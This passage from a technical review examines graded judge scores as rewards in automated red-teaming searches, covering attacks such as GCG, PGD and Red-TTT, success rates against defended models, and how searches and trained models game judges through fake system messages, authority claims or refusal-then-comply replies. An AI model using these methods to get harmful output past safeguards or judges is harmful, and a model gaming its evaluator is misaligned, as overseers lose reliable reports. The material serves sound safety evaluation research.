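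These corrections make no difference to some searches. Temperature scaling, the base-rate correction and Platt scaling with a positive slope all preserve the order of the candidates. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) confirmed this for temperature scaling by rescaling the "Yes" and "No" logits of two models. Higher temperatures improved the calibration of one model and had less effect on the other, while the AUROC of both stayed almost the same. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so if the reward is the log-odds, even the advantages stay exactly the same. Calibration can change the training only if the search uses probabilities as the reward or averages them before taking the log-odds.

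### Losses for very small probabilities

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu's paper of July 2026, compares four ways to score an estimate p of a small true probability q. Squared error is (p − q)². Log squared error is (log p − log q)², which depends only on the ratio of the two. The Itakura–Saito loss also depends only on the ratio, but penalises estimates that are too low more heavily:

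q/p − log(q/p) − 1

The fourth, which Parulekar and Liu introduce, is the shifted-power Bregman (SPB) loss:

q^(α−2−γ) · ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is 0. The parameter α controls the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. The loss penalizes both about equally at α = 1.5 and penalizes underestimates more when α is larger. Setting γ above 0 gives extra weight to the rarest events. With ε = 0 and γ = 0, the loss is proportional to the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2 and to squared error at α = 0.

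The table applies the four losses to a true probability of 0.00001. The SPB row uses γ = 0 and the value of ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for α = 1.5.

| Loss | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0000000081 | 0.000000000081 | 0.0000000001 |
| Log squared error | 5.3 | 5.3 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |
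| SPB, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | about 3,400 |

Squared error, like ECE, barely distinguishes an estimate of 0 from one that is ten times too low. It also penalises an estimate ten times too high 100 times as much as one ten times too low. If an estimate of 0 can receive an infinite loss, a single one makes the average infinite and hides how good the other estimates are. Soft scores can easily be 0 when "yes" is missing from an interface's list of likely tokens.

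Another drawback of log squared error is that it is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their honest best estimate. Under log squared error, a forecaster who thinks 0.001 and 0.00001 are equally likely to be the right probability does best by reporting their geometric mean, 0.0001, even though the honest estimate is their average, about 0.0005.

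The choice of loss can change which method appears best. Parulekar and Liu compared their version of adaptive multilevel splitting with an older method that tends to overestimate the rarest events. Splitting had the lower log squared error for all three language models they tested. The older method did better under the Itakura–Saito loss and under SPB with α = 2, which penalize underestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger.

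Using any of these losses on a judge would require knowing the true probability for each score. The closest substitute is the share of real instances among responses with similar scores. When that share is 1 in 10,000, estimating it roughly takes about 40,000 accurate labels.

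## Does rewarding the probability help a search find failures?

Two searches that rewarded a judge's probability of "yes" found many more jailbreaks than the methods their developers compared them with. Both searches also differed from those methods in other ways, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from rewarding the probability. The evidence on finding misaligned behaviour, rather than jailbreaks, comes from searches that used other graded signals. How much any of these signals can help depends partly on how the search uses the scores to produce the next round of candidates.

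### How selection rules treat small differences

A search that keeps its best few candidates uses only the order of the scores. Policy-gradient methods, which train the generator to make high-scoring inputs more likely, also use the sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose a round has eight candidates and seven of them score 0.000001. The table gives the advantage of the eighth candidate under three training rules. Changing the learning rate rescales a whole column, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

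| Score of the eighth candidate | Score minus the average of the others | GRPO | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 2.65 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 0.83 |

GRPO gives 2.65 (√7) in every row because it divides by the spread within the group. Many programs add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would cut the advantage in the first row to about 0.009 and leave the other two almost unchanged. The constant can therefore determine whether differences between very small scores have any effect.

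The third rule comes from Red-TTT, the search by Hu and colleagues. For n candidates with rewards r_i, the advantage is

A_i = exp(β r_i) / Σ_j exp(β r_j) − 1/n

where β sets how strongly the rule favours the top of the group. Red-TTT raises β in equal steps to 5 by the last round, and its reward counts the judge's probability twice. The table uses those final settings. Tiny differences almost vanish, while a candidate at 0.5 takes nearly all the weight.

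This rule suits a search because one success is enough. Suppose every input from one generator earns a reward of 0.3, while another generator's inputs earn 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first generator has the higher average, but the second will almost certainly produce a success within 120 attempts. Exponential weighting corresponds to maximising

J = (1/β) log E[exp(β r)]

which is close to the average reward when β is small and approaches the highest reward as β grows. At β = 5, J is 0.30 for the first generator and 0.55 for the second.

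The rule's effect depends on whether the reward is the probability or the log-odds. If the reward is the log-odds and β is 1, exponential weighting gives each candidate a weight proportional to its odds, so the candidate at 0.000002 gets twice the weight of the others and its advantage rises to about 0.1. Adam, a common optimiser, can also partly restore differences that the weighting had made tiny, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

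### Maximising the expected score

Attacks that edit a prompt piece by piece usually try to make the target model begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement. Geisler and colleagues point out that this goal ignores the rest of the reply. In one of their examples, an edited prompt gave Google's Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of opening with the phrase, but the rest of the model's reply was harmless.

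They replaced the fixed phrase with the judge's expected score. For an input x and a response y drawn from the target, the attack looks for the x that maximises

E[R(x, y)]

where R is the soft score. For a calibrated judge, as explained earlier, this average is the probability of a harmful response.

A miscalibrated judge can cause the search to select the wrong input. Suppose a judge scores clear cases correctly but gives vague replies a score of 0.3, although only 1 in 100 of them is harmful. An input that always produces vague replies then has an expected score of 0.3 but a real rate of harm of 0.01. Another input produces a clearly harmful reply one time in five and a flat refusal otherwise, so its expected score and real rate are both about 0.2. The search would select the first input. Errors that stretch or shift all the scores by the same amount don't cause this problem, because they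 leave the averages in the same order.

The attack improves the prompt by using a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

∇E[R] = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log P(y | x)]

The search is meant to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. At each step, the judge scores up to four complete responses and shortened versions of them. The search then compares hundreds of edited prompts by how much each one raises the target's probability of the high-scoring responses and lowers its probability of the others. This requires the target's token probabilities but not a new judge call for every edit.

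Geisler and colleagues added this objective to two existing attacks. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) changes one token at a time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the tokens as continuous quantities, then converts them back to text. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours for which the attack succeeded.

| Target | GCG, fixed phrase | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed phrase | PGD, judge's score |
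|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judge's score did better in all ten comparisons. The GCG runs used the same judge to supply the reward and to determine which attacks had succeeded, but the PGD runs used a smaller judge for the reward.

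The new objective also relied on responses that the target had not produced by itself. Early in an attack, a well-defended model refuses nearly every time, so Geisler and colleagues included a seed response, usually the same fixed phrase of agreement. The attack tried to raise or lower the probability of the seed, a random response, the greedy response and, once it had found one, the most likely harmful response.

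The paper's ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, shows how much these responses matter. With GCG on Llama 3 8B, the seed alone gave 35% success. Adding a random response gave 36%, and lengthening the seed as well gave 34%. Success rose to 56% when the attack also kept harmful responses it had already found, and to 73% with the greedy response. The gains came once the attack could keep a harmful response and build on it, since scoring a fresh response did not help by itself. In one example on Llama 3, a random response was harmful at step 7 and the greedy response at step 17, so the first success was not especially rare.

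Better seeds helped against a harder target, a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers. This defence disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The fixed-phrase attack succeeded on 2% of behaviours, and rewarding the judge's score raised that to 23%. When the seeds were harmful responses from successful attacks on the unprotected model, success reached 50%, although that figure covers only the behaviours for which those earlier attacks had worked.

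Saturation limited how much the probability could help, so Geisler and colleagues also scored the opening tokens of each response. The search compared only the first 40 tokens until it found a harmful opening, then compared the first 80. Because these partial scores reward progress along the response, even a yes-or-no verdict on each part would have provided some of the same guidance.

### Training the attacker during the search

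Red-TTT, from October 2026, updates the generator's weights while it attacks a single behaviour. It splits a budget of 120 prompts into 15 rounds of eight, trains the generator after every round, and starts again from the original generator for the next behaviour. Hu and colleagues use the reward

r = ρd + 2p + 0.3e

The four parts have different jobs:

- p is the HarmBench judge's probability of "Yes".
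- d is a rating of how convincing and specific the response is. It runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125 and is 0 for a refusal. The target model itself supplies the ratings when the program shows it a scoring guide.
- e gives a little credit for longer responses that do not refuse.
- ρ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the credit from d when the prompt shares too few words with the requested behaviour.

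Red-TTT rewards the judge's probability p, but it makes little use of differences among very small probabilities. One step in d adds as much to the reward as an increase of 0.0625 in p. When all the probabilities are below 0.01, the reward therefore depends mostly on the ratings and the credit for length, unless every response is a refusal. If every response is a refusal, d and e are both 0 and the reward depends only on p, but the differences in p are so small that exponential weighting gives all eight candidates almost the same weight.

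Across 12 combinations of attack method and target, Red-TTT succeeded on an average of 72.4% of behaviours, compared with 55.9% for sampling 120 prompts from the same generator without training. The gain ranged from 9 to 23 percentage points, and it shrank but remained when a separate judge rescored a subset of the results. Red-TTT also succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the behaviours that plain sampling had failed on. In one setting, the untrained generator needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT's success rate.

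The ablation used a generator without any special attack template, against Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66% |
| Without the HarmBench probability | 46% |
| Without the credit for longer responses | 54% |
| GRPO advantages instead of exponential weighting | 50% |
| Unnormalised advantages | 48% |
| Without reusing the best earlier prompts | 46% |
| No training, 120 samples | 49% |

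Removing the judge's probability lowered the success rate by 20 points and left Red-TTT no better than plain sampling, so the ratings and the length credit were not enough alone. But removing the reuse of earlier prompts lowered it just as much. A success rate measured on 200 behaviours has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences among the versions that scored between 46% and 50% could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the combination of components.

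The GRPO result fits the concern that dividing by the spread amplifies noise, but the unnormalised version did no better. Hu and colleagues' explanation is instead that exponential weighting helps the generator learn from rare successes.

They also tested two older methods, PAIR and TAP, in which a judge rates each response from 1 to 10 and the generator reads the rating before writing its next prompt. With the same budget of 120 prompts, PAIR averaged about 14% and TAP about 15%. This is weak evidence against written ratings, because PAIR and TAP also differ from Red-TTT in that they don't use the feedback to train the generator.

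### Probability against verdict

Neither study replaces the probability with the same judge's yes-or-no verdict while leaving the rest of the search unchanged. Geisler and colleagues compare the judge's score with a fixed phrase, which changes the whole objective. Hu and colleagues remove the probability from the reward, which also removes the verdict, since the verdict is just the probability thresholded at 0.5. The resulting 20-point drop shows that the judge's information was useful, but the verdict alone might have supplied most of it.

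Rewarding the probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict may make only a small difference. Red-TTT and the GCG attack used the same HarmBench judge, and Geisler and colleagues found that its scores were nearly binary. Rounding 0.999 to 1 and 0.0001 to 0 would hardly change the updates in either search. Rounding would matter mainly for candidates with intermediate scores, which were uncommon.

A direct test could run the same search with four rewards from one judge:

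- the verdict
- the verdict with ties broken at random
- the probability
- the log-odds

The random version is important because even meaningless differences between candidates let a search continue where ties would have stopped it. If the search succeeds more often with log-odds than with random tie-breaking, the log-odds' ordering of the "no" candidates must contain useful information. With 200 behaviours per version and success rates near 50%, chance could produce a gap of about 10 percentage points between two versions, so detecting smaller effects would require repeated runs or a comparison behaviour by behaviour.

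### Predicting where a conversation is heading

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, October 2026) did include random selection in an experiment on misaligned behaviour. It searched three sizes of Gemma 3 for 18 behaviours, including blackmail, disregard for animal welfare and encouragement of a user's delusions. An auditor model held conversations with each target, and a judge rated each turn from 0 to 1.

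A soft score grades the response that the target has just given. Jao and Lampinen wanted to predict what would happen later, so they worked backwards from finished conversations and gave each point in them a value:

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (average value of the continuations tried next)

r(s) is the judge's rating at that point. If the judge rates three successive turns 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first turn gets credit for leading towards the behaviour even though it showed none of it. A second version uses the best continuation instead of the average.

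They then trained a value probe, a linear formula that predicts this value from the target's internal activations. During the search, the auditor wrote two alternative next messages for each of four conversations. They kept the four most promising of the eight results and repeated this for 12 turns. In other runs, they chose the four at random or used Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts of how strongly the behaviour would appear.

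The table shows the highest rating each search reached, averaged over the 18 behaviours. Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, had the same token budget and followed one conversation at a time, but could go back. The probe in the table is the version trained on the best continuation.

| Target | Petri | Random selection | Value probe | Claude Opus 4.8 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
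| Gemma 3 12B | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement over Petri came from exploring several conversations at once, which added 0.15 to 0.24 even with random selection. The two kinds of probe added a further 0.06 to 0.10, a statistically clear gain at every model size. The forecasts did about as well as the probes but required 288 extra calls to Claude Opus 4.8 per audit.

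This is close to the experiment proposed earlier, which continues a search from both high-scored and low-scored failures. It supports the idea that a graded signal can identify better starting points. But the signal was a prediction of later ratings, not the probability of a verdict token, and the behaviours were not rare, since random selection already averaged more than 0.7 out of 1.

If a target almost never misbehaves, its own conversations contain few examples for training a probe. Jao and Lampinen instead used conversations with the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B. They fed the text into larger models, recorded those models' activations and trained new probes on the original ratings. On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, these probes worked as well as probes trained on the models' own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection. The method requires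 the target's activations, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a commercial interface.

### Scores trained on comparisons

A developer can also train a judge specifically to say which of two responses is worse. In February 2026, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, did this for 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not advocating rule by AI. A language model compared pairs of examples, each consisting of a user's query and a response, and picked the one that violated the principle more. A smaller model then learned a score r for each example such that

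P(a is worse than b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

with σ the sigmoid function from earlier sections. A gap of 2.2 means a 90% chance that the first example is worse. The score has no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't crowd against 0 as a probability does. The training pairs can also include two mild violations, or two responses that both obey the principle, which teaches the model to order cases that a yes-or-no judge would mark the same.

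Rahn and colleagues searched for categories of ordinary queries that often led to violations, because a highly specific prompt is unlikely to occur in real use. One of their two methods used reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the scores. The other needed only the order of the scores, because it kept the five highest-scoring examples, asked a language model what their queries had in common, and generated new queries from the answer.

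Both methods beat random sampling with the same budget of 102,400 queries. For the principle about AI rule, the best category for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 11.7 with reinforcement learning, 10.9 with the top-five method and 2.9 with random sampling. For religious discrimination, the averages were 4.8, 5.3 and −0.9, respectively. The top-five method found good categories with fewer queries, while reinforcement learning usually ended slightly higher. So when the score was informative, using only the order of the scores was enough to get most of the gain.

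Rahn and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better when the reward was the highest score among 16 queries in a category rather than the average score, even though they ranked the final categories by average score. This agrees with Red-TTT's emphasis on the best candidate in each group.

The same trained scores both guided the search and measured its success, but the examples include clear violations. When users asked Llama 3.1 8B for predictions about the distant future, it often replied that AI would rule or eliminate humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 used sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. To find such cases, Rahn and colleagues gave the minimum reward to queries that asked for the violation too openly. They did not test a judge's token probability as an alternative, so their results don't show whether the extra training was necessary.

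### Getting the signal from the target

A graded reward can also come from the target instead of the judge. When the wanted output is an exact string, Li and colleagues reward the log-probability that the target assigns to that string. This value changes with nearly every edit to the input, long before the target produces the string. However, most misbehaviour has no single wording. For example, a target could encourage self-harm in many ways.

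The propensity bound, which Transluce introduced in 2025, extends the idea to any response that fits a description. A summary of the work on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page calls it a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language. The method samples responses from a proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily, then corrects for how unlikely those responses are under the real target. If p is the target's distribution over responses, q is the proposal model's and S is a positive score from the judge, a bound of this kind is

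log E_p[S] ≥ E_q[log S + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The bound holds because the average under p equals the average of S · p/q under q, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Suppose every response from the proposal model fully shows the behaviour, with S = 1, and each has a log-probability 11.5 lower under the target than under the proposal model. The bound is then −11.5, so the target shows the behaviour at a rate of at least 0.00001. A search can raise the bound steadily without waiting for the target to show the behaviour.

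The bound is on the elicitation probability, while the soft score is for a single finished response. The bound can be far too low if the proposal model misbehaves in ways the target would not. In Schwettmann's example, a search with this reward found that a Qwen model would encourage self-harm when a simulated user described anxiety and depression.

Burzyński and colleagues compared the propensity bound with the curriculum described earlier, which restores the target's refusals in steps. A small change to the target's weights removes the refusals, and each step applies less of that change. The generator moves to the next step when its average score is high enough. The requests were all for dangerous materials or drugs, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about misaligned behaviour.

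| Test | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one behaviour: pairings with over 2% success, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Trained on eight behaviours: success on new ones, Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| Trained on eight behaviours: success on new ones, gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The curriculum did best when each generator had to learn one difficult behaviour, though some of those runs still found no successes. The propensity bound did best when one generator trained on several behaviours. The curriculum's step size also mattered. With only one intermediate version between the fully weakened target and the original, all three test runs failed after reaching the original.

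One cause of the propensity bound's poor results on single behaviours was that the generator often refused to write attack prompts, even at the end of training. When Burzyński and colleagues removed those refusals and tried again on one behaviour, only one of three runs succeeded. Making each group four times larger without removing the refusals produced no successes. A graded reward can only distinguish among the inputs the generator proposes, so a stalled search may need a better generator before it needs a more finely graded reward.

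## Can a search raise the score without producing the behaviour?

Yes, it can do so in three ways. A search that scores thousands of candidates will pick out those the judge mistakenly scored too high. It can drift towards surface features that often accompany the behaviour, such as harmful phrases, which may also appear in a refusal that quotes them. Or it can find text that influences the judge directly, regardless of what else the response contains. Selecting for higher scores is enough to produce all three forms of judge exploitation, without any intent to cheat.

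### Selecting the judge's lucky errors

Suppose a search scores 10,000 candidates, all harmless, and an error-free judge would give each one log-odds of −7, a soft score of about 0.001. The real judge adds an error to each candidate's log-odds, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The largest of the 10,000 errors is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7. An error of that size raises a harmless candidate's log-odds to +0.7, a soft score of 0.67, so the judge's greedy verdict is "yes".

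An error of at least 7 has a probability of about 1 in 4,300, so 10,000 harmless candidates produce two or three false "yes" verdicts. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about one real success in the same search. The largest error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 5.0 among 100 to 9.7 among a million, but it is proportional to the standard deviation of the judge's errors. If that standard deviation were 1, the highest-scoring of a million harmless candidates would reach only about −2.1, which is still a "no".

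*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of selection in real attacks. It tested five attacks on four open-weight models, and people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. According to the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, although its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. One of the attacks, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate, but it had the lowest after the paper multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful.

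A very high score should therefore be pulled back towards the average before anyone treats it as a measurement. Suppose the log-odds that candidates deserve have mean μ and variance τ², the judge's errors have variance σ², and both are normal. The best estimate for a candidate with observed log-odds x is then

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (x − μ)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. With τ = 1 and σ = 2 it is 0.2, so an observed +0.7 gives an estimate of about −5.5, which corresponds to a soft score of 0.004. If the candidates did not really differ, the fraction would be 0 and the estimate would return to −7.

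Applying the same formula to every candidate leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change if the judge is noisier on some kinds of response than on others. For example, suppose τ = 1 and one candidate scores −1 on a kind of response where σ is 2, while another scores −2 on a kind where σ is 0.5. The first score shrinks to −5.8 and the second only to −3.0, so the search should prefer the second candidate.

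Two groups of scores describe a behaviour that is either present or absent better than a single normal curve does. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is a real success, real successes score +3 on average, failures score −7 on average, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule gives a candidate at +0.7 an 8% chance of being real and a candidate at +3 a 96% chance, so candidates just past the "yes" threshold are much less likely to be real than those well beyond it. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, even +3 is weak evidence.

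Both calculations require developers to know how large the judge's errors are. Scoring the same response repeatedly with the same judge measures only the noise between runs, because the judge's systematic mistakes recur in every run. The spread of scores among responses that people have confirmed to be harmless gives a better estimate, provided those responses resemble the ones in the search.

### Why shared errors are worse

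A search builds new candidates from its best old ones, and a judge tends to make similar errors on similar responses. The calculations above leave this out because they treat errors as independent. Suppose each new version keeps its parent's error and adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 100 versions gains about 1.25, so a search that keeps the best version each round gains about 7.5 in six rounds. It reaches a false "yes" after 600 candidates. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 2, it would need 4,300 candidates on average.

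Averaging does not remove an error that all the candidates share. If the errors of K candidates have a correlation of c with each other, the variance of their average is

σ² · [c + (1 − c) / K]

With σ = 2, the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.4, and adding more candidates hardly reduces it. A family of similar prompts can therefore have a high average score just because the judge scores their shared style too high.

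### Drift towards surface features

Shared errors usually have a cause in the text. In a simple case from *Agentic Security*, the scorer counted refusals as jailbreaks because of the quoted phrase. A language-model judge is less crude, but it might also score a long, explicit refusal above a short one. A search that used this score as its reward would then produce longer, more explicit refusals.

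Raising the score without producing the behaviour is an old problem in reinforcement learning. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied language models trained against a learned reward and found that the gap between that reward and the real goal widens as training optimises the reward more strongly.

How soon a rising score stops reflecting the behaviour depends on how many of the accepted candidates are wrong at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training with a verifier that accepts some wrong responses. When half of the responses accepted at the start were wrong, correctness fell throughout the recorded training. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose at first and then fell, even though the verifier's reward kept rising. At 10%, correctness and reward both rose. In the example above, there are two or three false "yes" verdicts for each real success, so about 70% of the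 accepted candidates are wrong at the start.

Developers can look for misleading features before any search begins. In February 2026, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, described an automated method and applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. A reward model gives each response a single score and learns from comparisons, like the trained judge in Rahn and colleagues' search. The method has four steps:

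- A language model reads sample responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score.
- Another model rewrites responses to add or remove one feature and change as little else as possible.
- The program measures how much the feature changes the reward, and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the version that has it.
- It keeps the features that raise the reward but that Claude dislikes, asks for variations on them, and repeats the test.

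The method produced 17 candidate biases, in 7 of the 20 topics that Wang and colleagues tried. On new data, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both models. One of the strangest was extra spacing between words. The search first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, then doubled words, which lowered it further, and then wider gaps between words, which raised it. This shows how repeated variation can find a flaw that a one-off list of guesses would miss. Repeated variation also did better than proposing all the features at once, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

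Another bias, toward invented details, is more worrying in a search for deception or false claims. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. That gap corresponds to a 93% chance that the version with invented details is preferred, but Claude preferred it only 16% of the time.

Wang and colleagues caution that a model trained on these rewards might never learn the biases, because it may never write text that triggers them. They tested a reward model rather than a prompted judge, but their method needs only the scores, so developers could apply it to a soft score by measuring how much each feature changes the judge's log-odds of "yes" on harmless responses.

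### Text that acts on the judge

The response is part of the judge's input, so it can influence the judge directly. It might contain an instruction to the judge, a claim that someone has already checked it, or an apparently meaningless sequence found by an optimiser through trial and error. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested many such attacks and found that optimised text combined with long suffixes could inflate judges' scores substantially. The results depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its prompt.

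In most adversarial searches, the target writes the response, so the generator has to get the target to write the text that misleads the judge. This is often easier than getting it to produce the behaviour, because a target that refuses a dangerous request may still repeat a harmless-looking sentence.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (November 2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an audit could predict which flaw a model would exploit. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. The only reward was a judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on whether the answer matched a reference. They tried seven open-weight judges and measured the accuracy of six of them on the small model's ordinary answers, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Those six were between 93% and 99% accurate.

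Before training, Lyu and colleagues tested each judge on 14 kinds of answer that contained no mathematics. These included stray symbols, gibberish, bare assertions that the answer was correct, fake system messages, and phrases that introduced reasoning with none following. They measured the judge's false-positive rate for each kind on 471 problems. One judge's rate was at most 0.4% for every kind. Another judge, with 35 billion parameters, rejected nearly all of them but accepted one kind on 85% of problems.

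A flaw can affect training only if the model produces the text that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the false-positive rate by the rate at which the model wrote that kind of answer, and called the result exposure:

exposure = responses per step × production rate × false-positive rate

In one run, 2.1% of the model's responses contained a claim of authority for the answer, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. Another claim, that the answer followed from a theorem, appeared without proof in 0.6% of responses, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the expected number of accepted claims per step, or exposure, was 3.3 for the claim of authority and 1.4 for the theorem claim. The model exploited the claim of authority first, as its higher exposure predicted.

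The untrained model wrote any of these answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3% to 4%. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model then learned to exploit the judge. This table compares how often each measure identified the first flaw the model exploited.

| Measure taken before training | Correct predictions in 12 runs |
|---|---|
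| Exposure | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 |
| Production rate alone | 2 |

Exposure also identified the first flaw in all six runs whose fine-tuning data contained only two kinds of answer, and in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one kind. It was less useful later in a run, because once the model mostly gave one kind of empty answer, another kind that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced it.

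A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers gave little protection against exploitation. Of two related judges, models exploited the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. No model exploited a judge on easy problems. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so an empty answer that is rewarded gains little advantage when most of the others are too. On a hard problem it may be the only rewarded answer, which gives it a large advantage.

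A search for rare behaviour resembles the hardest problems in Lyu and colleagues' study, because nearly every response gets a "no". Suppose a misleading feature appears in 1% of responses and the judge accepts 5% of those. That produces one false "yes" per 2,000 responses, five times the rate of a behaviour that truly occurs once in 10,000. The comparison has limits, since Lyu and colleagues trained one small model on mathematics, planted the flaws in its habits, and looked only for kinds of answer they already knew about.

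### Is a soft score easier to exploit than a verdict?

A soft score can rise because a candidate is closer to fooling the judge, as well as because it is closer to the behaviour. In the earlier example of inherited errors, a search using soft scores could keep a harmless candidate whose log-odds had risen from −7 to −5.75 and build on it. The greedy verdict would be "no" at both values, so a search using verdicts would not favour the misleading version.

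Rewarding the judge's yes-or-no verdict instead of its probability of "yes" (the soft score) does not prevent exploitation. All the judges in Lyu and colleagues' study gave verdicts of 0 or 1. If the judge samples its verdict at a temperature of 1, many verdicts average out to the soft score. A search that maximises the average reward then has the same goal with either reward, so anything that exploits the soft score also exploits the sampled verdict. The soft score is only less noisy. Using log-odds as the reward does change the goal, because they magnify differences between very small probabilities.

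In the most direct experiment, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to respond safely to harmful requests. The first version's reward rose as the judge, Jev, gave a lower probability that the response was harmful. The second version received 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and it exploited the judge more. Exploitation here means producing harm that the judge misses, whereas in an adversarial search it means getting the judge to report behaviour that isn't there.

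Lee and colleagues counted the responses that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence but that a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled harmful. The table shows these as a share of all responses to harmful requests, early and late in training, for both runs of each version.

| Reward from the same judge | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Verdict thresholded at 0.5 | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

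Across all experiments, the share fell in each of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability, and seven of those decreases were statistically significant. It rose in two runs that used the thresholded verdict, both times significantly. One likely reason is that a threshold gives full reward to a response at 0.49, so a safer response would get no more reward. With the verdict, 92% of groups of responses to harmful requests also had no differences in reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability.

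This is good evidence that a soft score is not always easier to exploit, but it doesn't settle the question for rare behaviour. Qwen3Guard classified 10% to 20% of the early responses as harmful, so the behaviour was common. The increase was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, and the change there was not significant when measured with a second reference model. Human reviewers read responses only from runs that used the probability reward. They judged 13% of the 60 responses that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged to be harmful.

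The result also depended on the judge. When Lee and colleagues used the probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, missed harm as measured by the second reference model rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The trained model had apparently learned to produce a surface feature that makes WildGuard more likely to rate a response as safe.

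There is less evidence from adversarial search itself, and it is less favourable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included an attack by Geisler and colleagues that uses the judge's score as the reward. The share of responses that people rated harmful stayed roughly flat as the attacks it tracked went on. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, another judge ranked the Geisler attack's outputs with an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.64 for a version of the attack that doesn't use a judge. But all these responses had already been flagged once, which removes the easy cases and makes any judge look worse. The study also did not compare a soft score with a verdict from the same judge.

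### Testing the safeguards

Gates withhold reward from responses that fail a simple check. Red-TTT's reward includes the relevance and refusal gates described earlier. Hu and colleagues added the relevance gate because a search can earn good ratings with a fluent answer to an easier question. This gate gives full credit only if the prompt contains at least 30% of the important words in the description of the behaviour. In the final count, a response must also contain no phrases from a list of typical refusals.

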